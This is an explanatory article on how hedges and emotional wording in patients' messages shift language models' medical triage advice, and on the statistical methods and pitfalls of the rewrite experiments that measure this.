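# How hedging and emotional wording in prompts change what language models answer

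## Hedges, emotional wording and what counts as sensitivity

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reply to a user's message, called a prompt. The reply depends on the facts in the prompt and can also depend on how the user words them. Someone who sounds unsure, alarmed or emphatic may get different advice from someone who reports the same facts flatly. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor about a symptom and where bad advice can do physical harm.

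Suppose a man of 58 has chest pain and asks a chatbot what to do. He could write any of these:

- Plain: "I have had pain in my chest since this morning. It gets worse when I climb the stairs. Should I see a doctor today?"
- Hedged: "Sorry to bother you, I've sort of had a bit of pain in my chest since this morning. I think it maybe gets worse when I climb the stairs. I was just wondering if I should see a doctor today?"
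- Emphatic: "I'm really scared!! I have had pain in my chest since this morning and it definitely gets worse when I climb the stairs! Should I see a doctor TODAY?"

The messages describe pain in the same place that began at the same time and worsens with effort. Chest pain that worsens with effort is a standard warning sign of heart disease, so the man needs an urgent assessment whichever version he sends. A good reply might begin by calming him down if the message is emphatic, or ask how bad the pain is if it is hedged. On the face of it, both replies should direct him to the same care.

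The phrase "a bit of" may just be polite, or it may mean that the pain is mild, in which case the hedged message contains information that the plain one lacks.

### Hedges, intensifiers and emotional wording

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement, such as "maybe", "I think" or "sort of". The linguist George Lakoff, who popularized the term in the early 1970s, used it more narrowly for words that blur or sharpen the edges of a category. *Hedging*, the introduction to a volume on hedges in discourse, illustrates this with birds: it makes sense to call a penguin "sort of a bird", but not to describe a raven that way. Later linguists extended the term to phrases like "I suppose", which don't affect the category but show how committed the speaker is to the whole sentence.

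In everyday use, an intensifier is a word that strengthens a statement, such as "really" or "very". Grammarians often use the term more widely. hellog's *intensifier の分類* (2020) sets out a classification by Randolph Quirk and his co-authors in which intensifiers include both "amplifiers", such as "completely" and "terribly", and "downtoners", such as "almost" and "sort of". This makes "sort of" an intensifier as well as a hedge. The everyday sense is more useful for prompts because it separates words that strengthen a statement from words that weaken it.

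Emotional wording is language that shows the writer's feelings, either by naming them ("I am terrified") or through exclamations and intensifiers. Some intensifiers express both emotion and degree. For example, "terribly" in "It hurts terribly" conveys alarm and also how much it hurts.

No list of hedges can be complete because, as *Hedging* explains, no expression is a hedge by nature and almost any expression can become one in the right context. Researchers who count hedges therefore have to choose a list. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms, including words as plain as "or" and "if". Three reviewers labelled 386 of the terms as making a sentence less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. An experiment that adds "maybe" and "sort of" to a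 message tests those particular words, and the result may not apply to a patient who hedges by apologising first.

### Doubt and politeness

When a patient who has vomited writes, "it may have been blood", the hedge conveys that she saw a dark stain and could not tell what it was. Another patient writes, "I was sort of wondering whether to come in". She presumably knows whether she was wondering, so "sort of" is either politeness or just how she talks.

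The linguist Janet Holmes, whose account appears in *Gender Aspect of Hedging*, distinguishes between the epistemic function of a hedge, which is to mark uncertainty, and the affective function, which is to build or maintain good relations with the listener. Her distinction came out of a dispute about women's speech, which many researchers had described as tentative because of its hedges. According to Dixon and Foster (1997) in *Gender and Hedging*, Holmes argued that women's hedges express warmth and that it is typically men who use hedges to convey imprecision. Linguists still disagree about this, but if Holmes is right, a reader who takes every "sort of" for doubt will misread women more often than men.

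According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. A patient writing to a doctor about a frightening symptom meets both conditions. So a heavily hedged message is poor evidence that the matter is trivial, and might even be slight evidence that it is serious. It is less clear whether people defer to a chatbot as they do to a doctor.

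Even when a hedge expresses doubt, it doesn't indicate how much. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. People also took the word to mean a higher probability when the condition was more serious. They judged "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia, though the two were equally common. One plausible reason is that listeners assume speakers soften bad news.

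How people interpret hedges also varies between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked about ten speakers of each of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases conveyed. In English the average range ran from 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers gave lower values than others to phrases meant to sound certain, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases meant to sound very unsure. The phrases came from a chatbot's answers to quiz questions, so we can learn little about patients from the exact numbers. But "maybe" evidently doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so there is no single correct amount by which a model should discount a hedged symptom.

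### Triage and its two errors

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. A nurse receiving patients at an emergency department does this, and so does a chatbot that answers "call an ambulance" or "rest and see how you feel tomorrow". *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) describes it as sorting people into emergency, urgent, non-urgent and self-care.

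Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is recommending more. If the man's heart is causing his pain, advice to take an antacid and wait would be under-triage, and the delay could kill him. Sending an ambulance for heartburn would be over-triage. It ties up a crew that someone else may need, and it can expose the patient to the risks of unnecessary tests and treatments.

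Human professionals make both errors often. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies that make digital health tools, collected published rates:

| Setting | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, including telephone lines | 10–19% | 13–19% |
| Emergency care | 5–23% | 10–35% |

There is little real-world evidence on automated triage tools. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with actual patients and found four. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. The study that reported 2% counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm, so its figure is not quite the same measure as the 17.2%. All four tools followed fixed rules, and no study of a generative model met the criteria.

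Health services usually accept a good deal of over-triage to avoid a little under-triage. *Improving the prioritization of children at the emergency department* (2021) proposed that finding one more truly urgent patient justifies over-triaging up to nine others. Its own change to the triage rules over-triaged 536 more patients and under-triaged 200 fewer, well within that limit. No agreed limits exist for advice given at a distance, so *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) set its own, at under 5% for under-triage of urgent cases and under 30% for over-triage. These limits are judgements about values as much as medicine, but they all allow more over-triage than under-triage. If wording changes a model's advice, a change towards less care is therefore normally more dangerous than one towards more care.

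### Where style carries content

Hedges and emotional wording can often be removed from a message without changing the facts. Deleting "I was just wondering" from the man's message, for example, loses no medical information. But Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to each other, found hedges that are harder to remove. *Hedging* gives their examples. "I think his feet were blue" expresses the speaker's doubt without changing the colour, while "His feet were sort of blue" changes the colour. The linguist John Skelton objected that this distinction holds only for sentences in the abstract and breaks down in actual use. Patients' messages support his objection, because the same two words can either express doubt or change the description.

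A hedge in an emergency call can carry medical information. After the heart stops, a person may gasp by reflex for a few minutes, which doctors call agonal breathing. It looks like breathing but does not keep the person alive. Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *‘She’s sort of breathing’*, analysed 176 calls to the ambulance service in Perth, Australia, about patients whose cardiac arrest paramedics later confirmed. Asked whether the patient was breathing, 113 callers said yes in some form, and 50 of those qualified it with answers such as "yes but gasping" or "yep just". The call-takers entered "breathing" into the system after 94% of both the qualified and the plain answers. They recognised the arrest in 36% of calls with a qualified yes and 22% of calls with a plain yes, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers deliberately picked about half their sample from missed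 arrests, so call-takers recognise arrests more often than these percentages suggest. Still, the qualification was often the only sign in the answer that the patient was dying. Changing "she's sort of breathing" to "she's breathing" would remove that sign, so a model is right to respond more urgently to "sort of" here.

A caller's honest doubt in such a call is also a reason for caution. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, found that when callers said they were unsure about the breathing, 77% of the patients really were in cardiac arrest. That figure should be read with care, because the study covered only calls that call-takers had already treated as arrests, and 85% of all of those were genuine. Call-takers interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (2023) said they assume the worst when an answer about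 breathing is uncertain, and would rather send two ambulances and stand one down. Confident answers can also be wrong. A call-handler quoted in *All sorts of colours of emotions* (2025) recalled callers who insist "oh yeah they're breathing" while the patient's failing breaths are audible in the background.

"A bit of chest pain" is less clear-cut, because the patient may have mild pain or may be understating severe pain. One man interviewed for *A qualitative study in rural and urban areas* (2006) worried about telephone advice because "unless you are medical you could put the emphasis on the wrong thing". The reasonable response is to ask how severe the pain is and what it stops the patient from doing. Telling the patient to wait a few days would be unreasonable even if the pain is mild, because mild pain does not rule out a heart attack.

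Distress raises the same problem. A person who writes "I feel as if I'm about to die" may be having a panic attack, but a sudden sense of doom is also a recognised symptom of a severe allergic reaction. If the writer has just eaten peanuts and mentions swollen lips, the fear is part of the evidence for a reaction. A model could reasonably treat the case as more urgent, or ask about breathing and swelling. It would be unreasonable, though, to take the man's "I'm really scared!!" as proof that anxiety explains the pain he gets when climbing stairs. Some would treat tone in general as evidence of how ill a person is, but that is harder to defend because the same tone can come from temperament.

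Hedges in a clinician's notes are usually part of the medical content. "Likely pneumonia" and "possibly pneumonia" are different judgements. Zhou and colleagues studied the changes that clinicians in California made to notes drafted by software from recorded consultations before signing them. In the reworded passages alone, 4,803 note sections went from no hedge to at least one, and 3,135 went from at least one to none. The most common swap of one hedging term for another was from "likely" to "possibly". An experimenter who inserts "possibly" into a diagnosis therefore changes the medical content, and a model that then answers differently may be responding correctly to that change.

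### Telling sensitivity from other changes

Here, a model is sensitive to style when a change of wording alone changes its recommendation. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's answers to a message and to a rewrite, a version in a different style that is meant to keep the same facts.

Two answers can differ for reasons other than hedging or emotional wording. Chatbots usually generate their words partly at random, so the same message sent twice may get "see a doctor today" and then "see a doctor this week". Researchers have to subtract this random variation, called the resampling baseline, before they attribute a difference to the wording. The rewrite may also have changed the facts, by turning "pain" into "mild pain" or dropping the detail about the stairs, so a different answer may be correct.

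Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. If a patient writes "it's just indigestion, isn't it?" and the model says yes, it has followed his opinion about the cause. "I think it maybe gets worse when I climb the stairs" hedges the description of a symptom but gives no opinion about the cause. Some messages both hedge and indicate the answer the user would like, such as "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing."

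## How the sensitivity is measured

Most of the evidence on hedging and emotional wording comes from experiments that compare a model's answers to original messages with its answers to rewritten versions. These experiments need careful design, because a careless one can produce a large apparent effect of wording when there is none, or miss a real effect.

### The rewrite experiment

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, worked through these steps:

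1. They chose the messages. Sixty-one belonged to cancer cases that GPT-4 had written, each with a question from the patient, and 147 were health questions that people had posted on Reddit.
2. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrite the messages. For the "uncertain" version they told it to add phrases such as "kind of" and "possibly", and for the "colorful" version exclamations and words such as "really" and "very". One message that began "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version.
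3. They sent every version to four models, three times each. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.7, so that repeated replies could differ.
4. They reduced each reply to decisions. The models answered in free text, and Llama-3-8B then read each answer and extracted three yes-or-no recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or some other resource.
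5. They compared the decisions for the original with those for the rewrite, and also compared repeated runs of the original with each other to get the resampling baseline.

### Shift rate and reduced-care rate

Each decision points towards more care (+) or less care (−). Recommending a visit or a test counts as +, and so does advising against managing at home. For case $i$, let $T_i$ be the decision from the original message, $T_i^*$ the decision from the rewrite and $T_i'$ the decision from a second run of the original. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $n$ cases in all,

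$$\text{shift rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T_i \neq T_i^*] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T_i \neq T_i']$$

$$\text{reduced-care rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T_i = +,\, T_i^* = -] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T_i = +,\, T_i' = -]$$

A third rate counts only the reductions that were mistakes. It needs a clinician's verdict $V_i$ on each case, and it divides by $m$, the number of cases that have one:

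$$\text{reduced-care error rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[T_i = +,\, T_i^* = -,\, V_i = +] \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[T_i = +,\, T_i' = -,\, V_i = +]$$

In *The Medium is the Message*, clinicians' verdicts covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit cases.

The reduced-care rate is a share of all cases, including those where the original advice was already to stay at home and could not go any lower. Suppose a model sends 20 of 200 patients to a doctor, but no longer sends 10 of them when the prompts are hedged. The reduced-care rate is then 5% before the baseline is subtracted, although half of the patients originally sent to a doctor no longer are. The error rate is likewise a share of all cases with a verdict, so it doesn't measure what proportion of the reductions were wrong.

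Here is an invented example with 200 messages and a single decision, whether the patient should see a doctor.

| Comparison | Towards less care | Towards more care | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and a second run of the original | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%) |
| Original and hedged version | 17 (8.5%) | 9 (4.5%) | 26 (13%) |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 1.5 points | 7 points |

The shift rate is 7 points, of which 5.5 are reduced care. Without the second run, a researcher would have reported 13%, nearly twice as much. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 200 messages, and its rough 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points.

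A less obvious drawback of subtracting the baseline is that the shift rate can miss a real change when a model is undecided. Let $p$ be the chance that a single run on the original message recommends more care, and $q$ the chance for the rewrite. If the runs are independent, that message adds $(q-p)(1-2p)$ to the shift rate and $p(p-q)$ to the reduced-care rate. If the model is evenly split on the original ($p = 0.5$) and hedging cuts the chance of a referral to $q = 0.1$, two runs of the original disagree half the time, and so do a run of the original and a run of the hedged version. The shift rate for this message is therefore zero, even though its reduced-care rate is 20 percentage points.

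So a reduced-care rate can be larger than the shift rate that is supposed to include it. In *The Medium is the Message*, hedging raised reduced care on the question about visits by 2.4 points but raised the overall shift rate by only 1.8. Taken at face value, those figures mean that changes towards more care became rarer than they were under resampling. A simple safeguard is to also report the change in the number of patients who get the recommendation, which in the invented example is 8 fewer out of 200, or 4 points.

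Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to remove the randomness and the need for a baseline. Gourabathina and colleagues tried this as a check and assumed a baseline of 0%, but their summary table lists 24% for the unchanged messages and between 24% and 33% for the rewrites. The two baselines cannot both be right, so the check adds little to the main experiment.

### Flat accuracy and changing answers

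Accuracy is the usual way to score a medical model, but it can stay the same even when hedging changes the model's answers. Suppose that doctors have judged all 200 invented cases and that the model agrees with them on 160 of the originals, which is 80%. Of the 17 patients whom hedging moves towards less care, 10 needed to see a doctor and 7 did not. Of the 9 whom it moves towards more care, 6 needed to see a doctor and 3 did not. Hedging has then made 13 right answers wrong and 13 wrong answers right, so accuracy is still 80%.

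Although accuracy is unchanged, four more people who need a doctor are now told to stay at home, and four fewer make a trip they didn't need. Under-triage is normally the worse error, so the model has become more dangerous. The reduced-care error rate reflects this change. The 10 mistaken reductions are 5% of the cases, and if 4 of the 6 reductions under resampling were also mistakes, that 2% is subtracted to give a rate of 3 percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues also found in their real data that mistaken reductions in care rose while overall accuracy held steady.

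### Whether any rewording would do the same

The resampling baseline can't show whether hedging matters more than any other change of wording, so a comparison with paraphrased prompts is also needed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style medical cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it did so in 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

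Longer edits change more answers, so Yang and colleagues compare every rewrite with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). When they raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers about managing at home that changed rose from 6% to 14%.

They applied this test to messages that Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues released in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) for comparing models with clinicians. In 14 of the 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model, the answers changed more than resampling could explain, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Across five measures, 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. All 5 of those tests involved the "colorful" rewrites on the smaller of two models, and none involved hedging.

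To check that the test could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the smaller model whether the patient was male. The answer changed 87% of the time, far above the paraphrase baseline. But the medical data covered only 100 cases, so the test could miss a modest effect. Yang and colleagues also point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a clinical text, which raises the baseline that the effect of hedging has to exceed.

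The largest gap is that all five measures capture how much the answers change, but not whether patients end up with more or less care. In the invented example, hedging changed 26 answers, and 17 of those changes reduced care. If a paraphrase also changed 26 answers, 13 in each direction, the number of changes would be the same for both, even though hedging reduced care more often.

Regression can recover the direction. Yang and colleagues demonstrate it on professional biographies, asking a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They coded each rewrite as $d_i = +1$ if it made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male, and fitted

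$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's log-odds of answering "professor" and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. For the larger model, $\beta$ was about −0.5, a clear bias against women. The number of changed answers exceeded the paraphrase baseline by just 0.7 percentage points. Researchers could do the same for hedging by adding hedges to some messages and removing them from others.

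The right baseline depends on the question. Showing that hedging itself lowers the level of care requires the paraphrase baseline. The resampling baseline is the relevant one for a patient who loses a referral because of how she worded her message, since it doesn't help her that some other rewording would have lost it too.

### Measures other than changed answers

Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the model's usual answer. For example, if the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the usual answer is still "yes". Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can compare them directly, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over the possible answers of $P \log(P/Q)$, where $P$ is an answer's probability after the original message and $Q$ its probability after the rewrite. In this example it is about 0.05,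 whereas identical probabilities would give 0. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, such measures detected effects that counting changed answers usually missed. However, they require probabilities that many commercial systems do not reveal, and they suit short fixed answers better than free text.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method for systems that return only text. The researcher collects many replies to each version of a prompt, converts every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and tests whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. This would catch changes that comparing only yes-or-no decisions would miss. It would also flag a reply that calms a frightened patient before giving the same advice, a change most people would want.

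Mutual information is a more troublesome measure. It expresses how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the rewrite. If $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases in which the original gets answer $a$ and the rewrite gets answer $b$, then

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the overall shares of each answer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* treats a higher score as a sign of more stable decisions. That is reasonable when a model says "yes" about half the time. But a model that says "yes" to everyone has $P(a,b)$, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ all equal to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. It never changes its mind and gets the lowest possible score. Five invented models, each answering 200 messages and their rewrites, show how far the score can stray from stability:

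| Answers to the original messages | Answers that change after rewriting | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yes, 100 no | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 yes, 100 no | 20 (10 in each direction) | 0.53 |
| 196 yes, 4 no | 0 | 0.14 |
| 200 yes | 0 | 0 |
| 100 yes, 100 no | 200 | 1.00 |

The last model reverses every answer and still ties for the top score, because its answer to the original perfectly predicts its answer to the rewrite. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers, would show the reversal with a value of −1. But phi is undefined for the model that always says "yes", because the formula divides zero by zero. When Yang and colleagues simulated a question on which 99 of 100 answers were "yes", neither mutual information nor phi detected an effect of any size.

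Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, but the measure is misleading when answers are this one-sided. They used it to conclude that clinicians are steadier than models. However, clinicians recommended managing at home much more often, so clinicians could have scored higher just because their answers were more varied. For a separate experiment on summaries and conversations, the researchers used the share of answers that changed, which doesn't have this flaw.

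### Rewrites that change more than the style

Everything so far assumes that the rewrite keeps the facts, but even a short edit can change them. Adding "I think" to "I've developed a rash" casts doubt on something the patient can see on her own arms, and a doctor could reasonably respond differently.

Rewriting a message's style can also change its length and sentiment. In *The Medium is the Message*, the "colorful" rewrites made the cancer messages about 15% longer, and the "uncertain" rewrites made them about 6% longer. The "colorful" versions were meant to imitate patients with a dramatic manner, yet their sentiment scores were less negative than those of the originals (−0.63 against −0.74). Hedging made the cancer messages slightly less negative and the Reddit messages slightly more negative. A model that responds to length or sentiment could therefore appear to respond to style.

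In a test of commercial chatbots, reviewers checked 60 rewrites and judged that 8 had altered the urgency or the content. At that rate, about 27 of the 200 rewrites in the invented example would be faulty, as many as the answers that changed. Not every faulty rewrite changes the answer, but enough could that someone has to read the rewrites before trusting a shift rate of a few points.

Such faults are more likely when a weak model rewrites the prompts. Both of the 2025 studies used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched to the stronger GPT-4o and gave it hand-picked examples to follow. Even a capable model may hedge in a tidy way that few patients would. Simple rules avoid the problem for some changes, though no such rule exists for hedging in general. To test exclamation marks, *The Medium is the Message* used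 a short program that replaced the full stop at the end of each statement with an exclamation mark and changed nothing else.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Some of the damage can be corrected afterwards. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for experiments on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Applied to hedging, the procedure would be to have the rewriter turn a plain message into a hedged one and then turn the hedged one back into a plain one. The researcher compares those two rewrites and leaves the original out:

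$$\text{effect} = R(\text{hedged rewrite}) - R(\text{plain rewrite of the hedged rewrite})$$

where $R$ is the model's score for the text. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so habits such as fixing spelling mistakes affect both and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a case where they knew the right answer. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o, asked only to make it start with a consonant, also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more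 errors, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

The proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature under study is present. Both assumptions may fail for hedging. Suppose the rewriter changes "pain" to "mild pain" whenever it adds a hedge, and deletes "mild" when it removes the hedge. The two rewrites then differ in the severity of the pain as well as in the hedge, and the correction does not remove that error. A yes-or-no decision can easily violate the second assumption, because a corrected spelling mistake may matter only when the model was already close to changing its answer. The model's probability of recommending care would suit the method better.

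The three medical papers all compare the rewritten message with the original. A second rewrite would cost little, since Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

### Reading the replies

In *The Medium is the Message*, Llama-3-8B, one of the four models tested, also extracted the decisions from the replies. Extraction errors that are equally common for both versions of a message also raise the baseline, so subtracting it largely removes them. Errors that depend on the message's style are more of a problem. For example, if a reply to an alarmed patient opens with two sentences of reassurance, a weak extraction model might misread them as advice to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report checking by hand that the extracted decisions matched the replies, so this is less of a worry than in a study without such a check.

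Some replies don't fit a yes-or-no question even when they are clear. "See a doctor if it gets worse" can be read as recommending either a visit or waiting at home. For an additional question about urgency, Gourabathina and colleagues used a rule that advice depending on worsening symptoms did not count as urgent. Any fixed rule works as long as the reader applies it the same way to both versions.

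When a model grades the answers, its instructions are also a prompt, and their wording may affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for models that grade other models' output. None of six prompt features, including length and how the prompt described the judge's role, predicted how well different models agreed when they used the same prompt. There is no evident rule for writing a good grading prompt, so a careful study would try several and check the results against human graders.

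In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring methods produce much of the sensitivity that earlier work attributed to models. They gave seven models standard test questions in 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Those scores were based on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, not on written answers. When another model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

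This is a strong argument against the old scoring method, but weaker evidence on whether individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues measured the spread of accuracy, which can stay flat while answers change in both directions. They also had people grade a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions, the answer switched between right and wrong at least once across the 12 templates. That figure isn't comparable to a shift rate, because 12 templates give an answer many more chances to change than a single rewrite does. The templates also varied the instructions and the answer format, but not the user's tone.

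The medical studies did not use the method that failed badly for Gemma-2, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* has a related limitation. It used forced choice, telling the models to answer with only "yes" or "no". This rules out a follow-up question about how bad the pain is, which is often the best response to a hedged message. It also forces an answer when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, so a trivial edit can reverse the result.

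Forced choice can also hide serious changes. The question about visits counted a clinic, urgent care and the emergency department all as "yes". If hedging changed "go to the emergency department now" to "see your doctor this week", the recorded answer would still be "yes". Sorting free-text replies into yes and no loses the same distinction. A scale with several levels of urgency would keep it.

### Which cases enter the comparison

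A fair comparison uses the same cases in both conditions, but *Sense and Sensitivity* used different sets. Its unaltered condition included 166 Reddit cases and 59 cancer cases, while each tone condition included 195 and 100. The unaltered condition also included two other sets of cases that had no tone rewrites. If a model were right on 90% of the 225 shared cases and 70% of the 70 extra cases in each tone condition, its accuracy would appear to fall from 90% to about 85% under a change of tone, even if tone had no effect. Comparing each rewrite only with its own original removes this error.

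In a follow-up analysis, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite, and recomputed the accuracy on the unaltered messages for exactly those cases. This filter is sensible because if physicians don't change their advice, the rewrite probably did not change the medical facts much. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent.

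The selection is a poor basis for comparing physicians with models, though. Suppose physicians and a model each change their recommendation at random in 10% of cases. Keeping only the cases in which the physicians stood firm lowers their rate to zero but leaves the model's at 10%, although the two were equally unstable. The models' changes on the remaining cases are still informative. For a fair comparison, researchers could choose the cases using one group of physicians and then measure how often a second group changes its recommendations.

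## Experiments that rewrite patient messages and clinical notes

*The Medium is the Message* set the pattern for medical experiments on hedged and emotional wording. Each of its cancer cases has a short medical record listing the diagnosis, treatments and medicines, followed by a message from the patient. The tone rewrites changed only the message. Its Reddit posts are informal and have no medical record attached.

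Gourabathina and colleagues told the models to answer as an oncologist or a primary care physician, and to ask for more information if they needed it. This setup is more like a hospital system that drafts doctors' replies than a chatbot a patient uses at home. They tested GPT-4, a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current chatbots.

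Two of the nine rewrites made the tone of the message "uncertain" or "colorful". Two more swapped the patient's gender or removed mentions of it. The other five made mechanical changes. They added exclamation marks, put typing errors in about 3% of characters, inserted stray spaces and line breaks, or changed the text to all lower case or all capitals. Most of the rewrites represented a particular group of patients. For example, the uncertain wording imitated people with health anxiety, and the typing errors imitated people with limited English or little experience of computers.

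These are the results for the two tone rewrites, in percentage points above the resampling baseline, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages:

| Rewrite | Decision | Shift rate | Reduced-care rate | Reduced-care error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorful" | Manage at home | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| "Colorful" | Visit | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "Colorful" | Test, referral or other resource | 6.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
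| "Uncertain" | Manage at home | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| "Uncertain" | Visit | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| "Uncertain" | Test, referral or other resource | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 |

An error rate of 5.9 points means that, for every 1,000 patients with a clinician's verdict, "colorful" wording led the models to wrongly switch about 59 more to managing at home than resampling alone would. For hedging, the figure is about 23. Hedging's reduced-care and error rates for tests and referrals are too close to zero to count as effects.

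### Hedging compared with typos and capitals

The mechanical rewrites show how much of this to attribute to tone:

| Rewrite | Shift rate, manage at home | Reduced-care rate, manage at home | Reduced-care error rate, manage at home | Reduced-care rate, visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
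| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Typing errors, extra spaces and changed capitals shifted self-management advice by 5.4 to 7.0 points. Hedging shifted it by 9.8 points, which is 2.8 to 4.4 more than these mechanical changes did. That difference is hard to tell from chance, since the paper's margin of error for hedging is plus or minus 3.9 points. Hedging shifted advice on visits, and on tests and referrals, no more than the mechanical changes did.

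The gender rewrites are another useful comparison because the same small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote both them and the tone rewrites. Any other small changes it may have made while editing would affect both sets. Measured against the gender rewrites, the excess for hedging on self-management is only 2.0 to 2.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because changing the gender can itself affect the advice.

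Hedging seems to stand out even less when only reductions in care are counted. Putting a message into lower case moved more patients towards managing at home than hedging did, and it also caused more patients to lose a recommendation to visit.

The evidence that "colorful" wording changes answers is stronger. Of the nine rewrites, it had the highest shift rate and error rate on all three decisions. Exclamation marks alone had about the same effect as typing errors, so the added words probably matter more than the punctuation. But "colorful" rewrites also added the most text, and longer edits change more answers whatever their tone. Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that "colorful" wording reduced care the most. This is true for self-management but not for visits, because extra spaces, lower case and a swapped gender each reduced visit recommendations slightly more.

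It is also uncertain whether emotional wording disrupts answers more than hedging does. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the temperature at zero, 27.0% of self-management decisions changed under hedging and 25.5% under "colorful" wording, reversing the order found in the main experiment. The unexplained 24% baseline makes this check weak evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that emotional wording is more disruptive.

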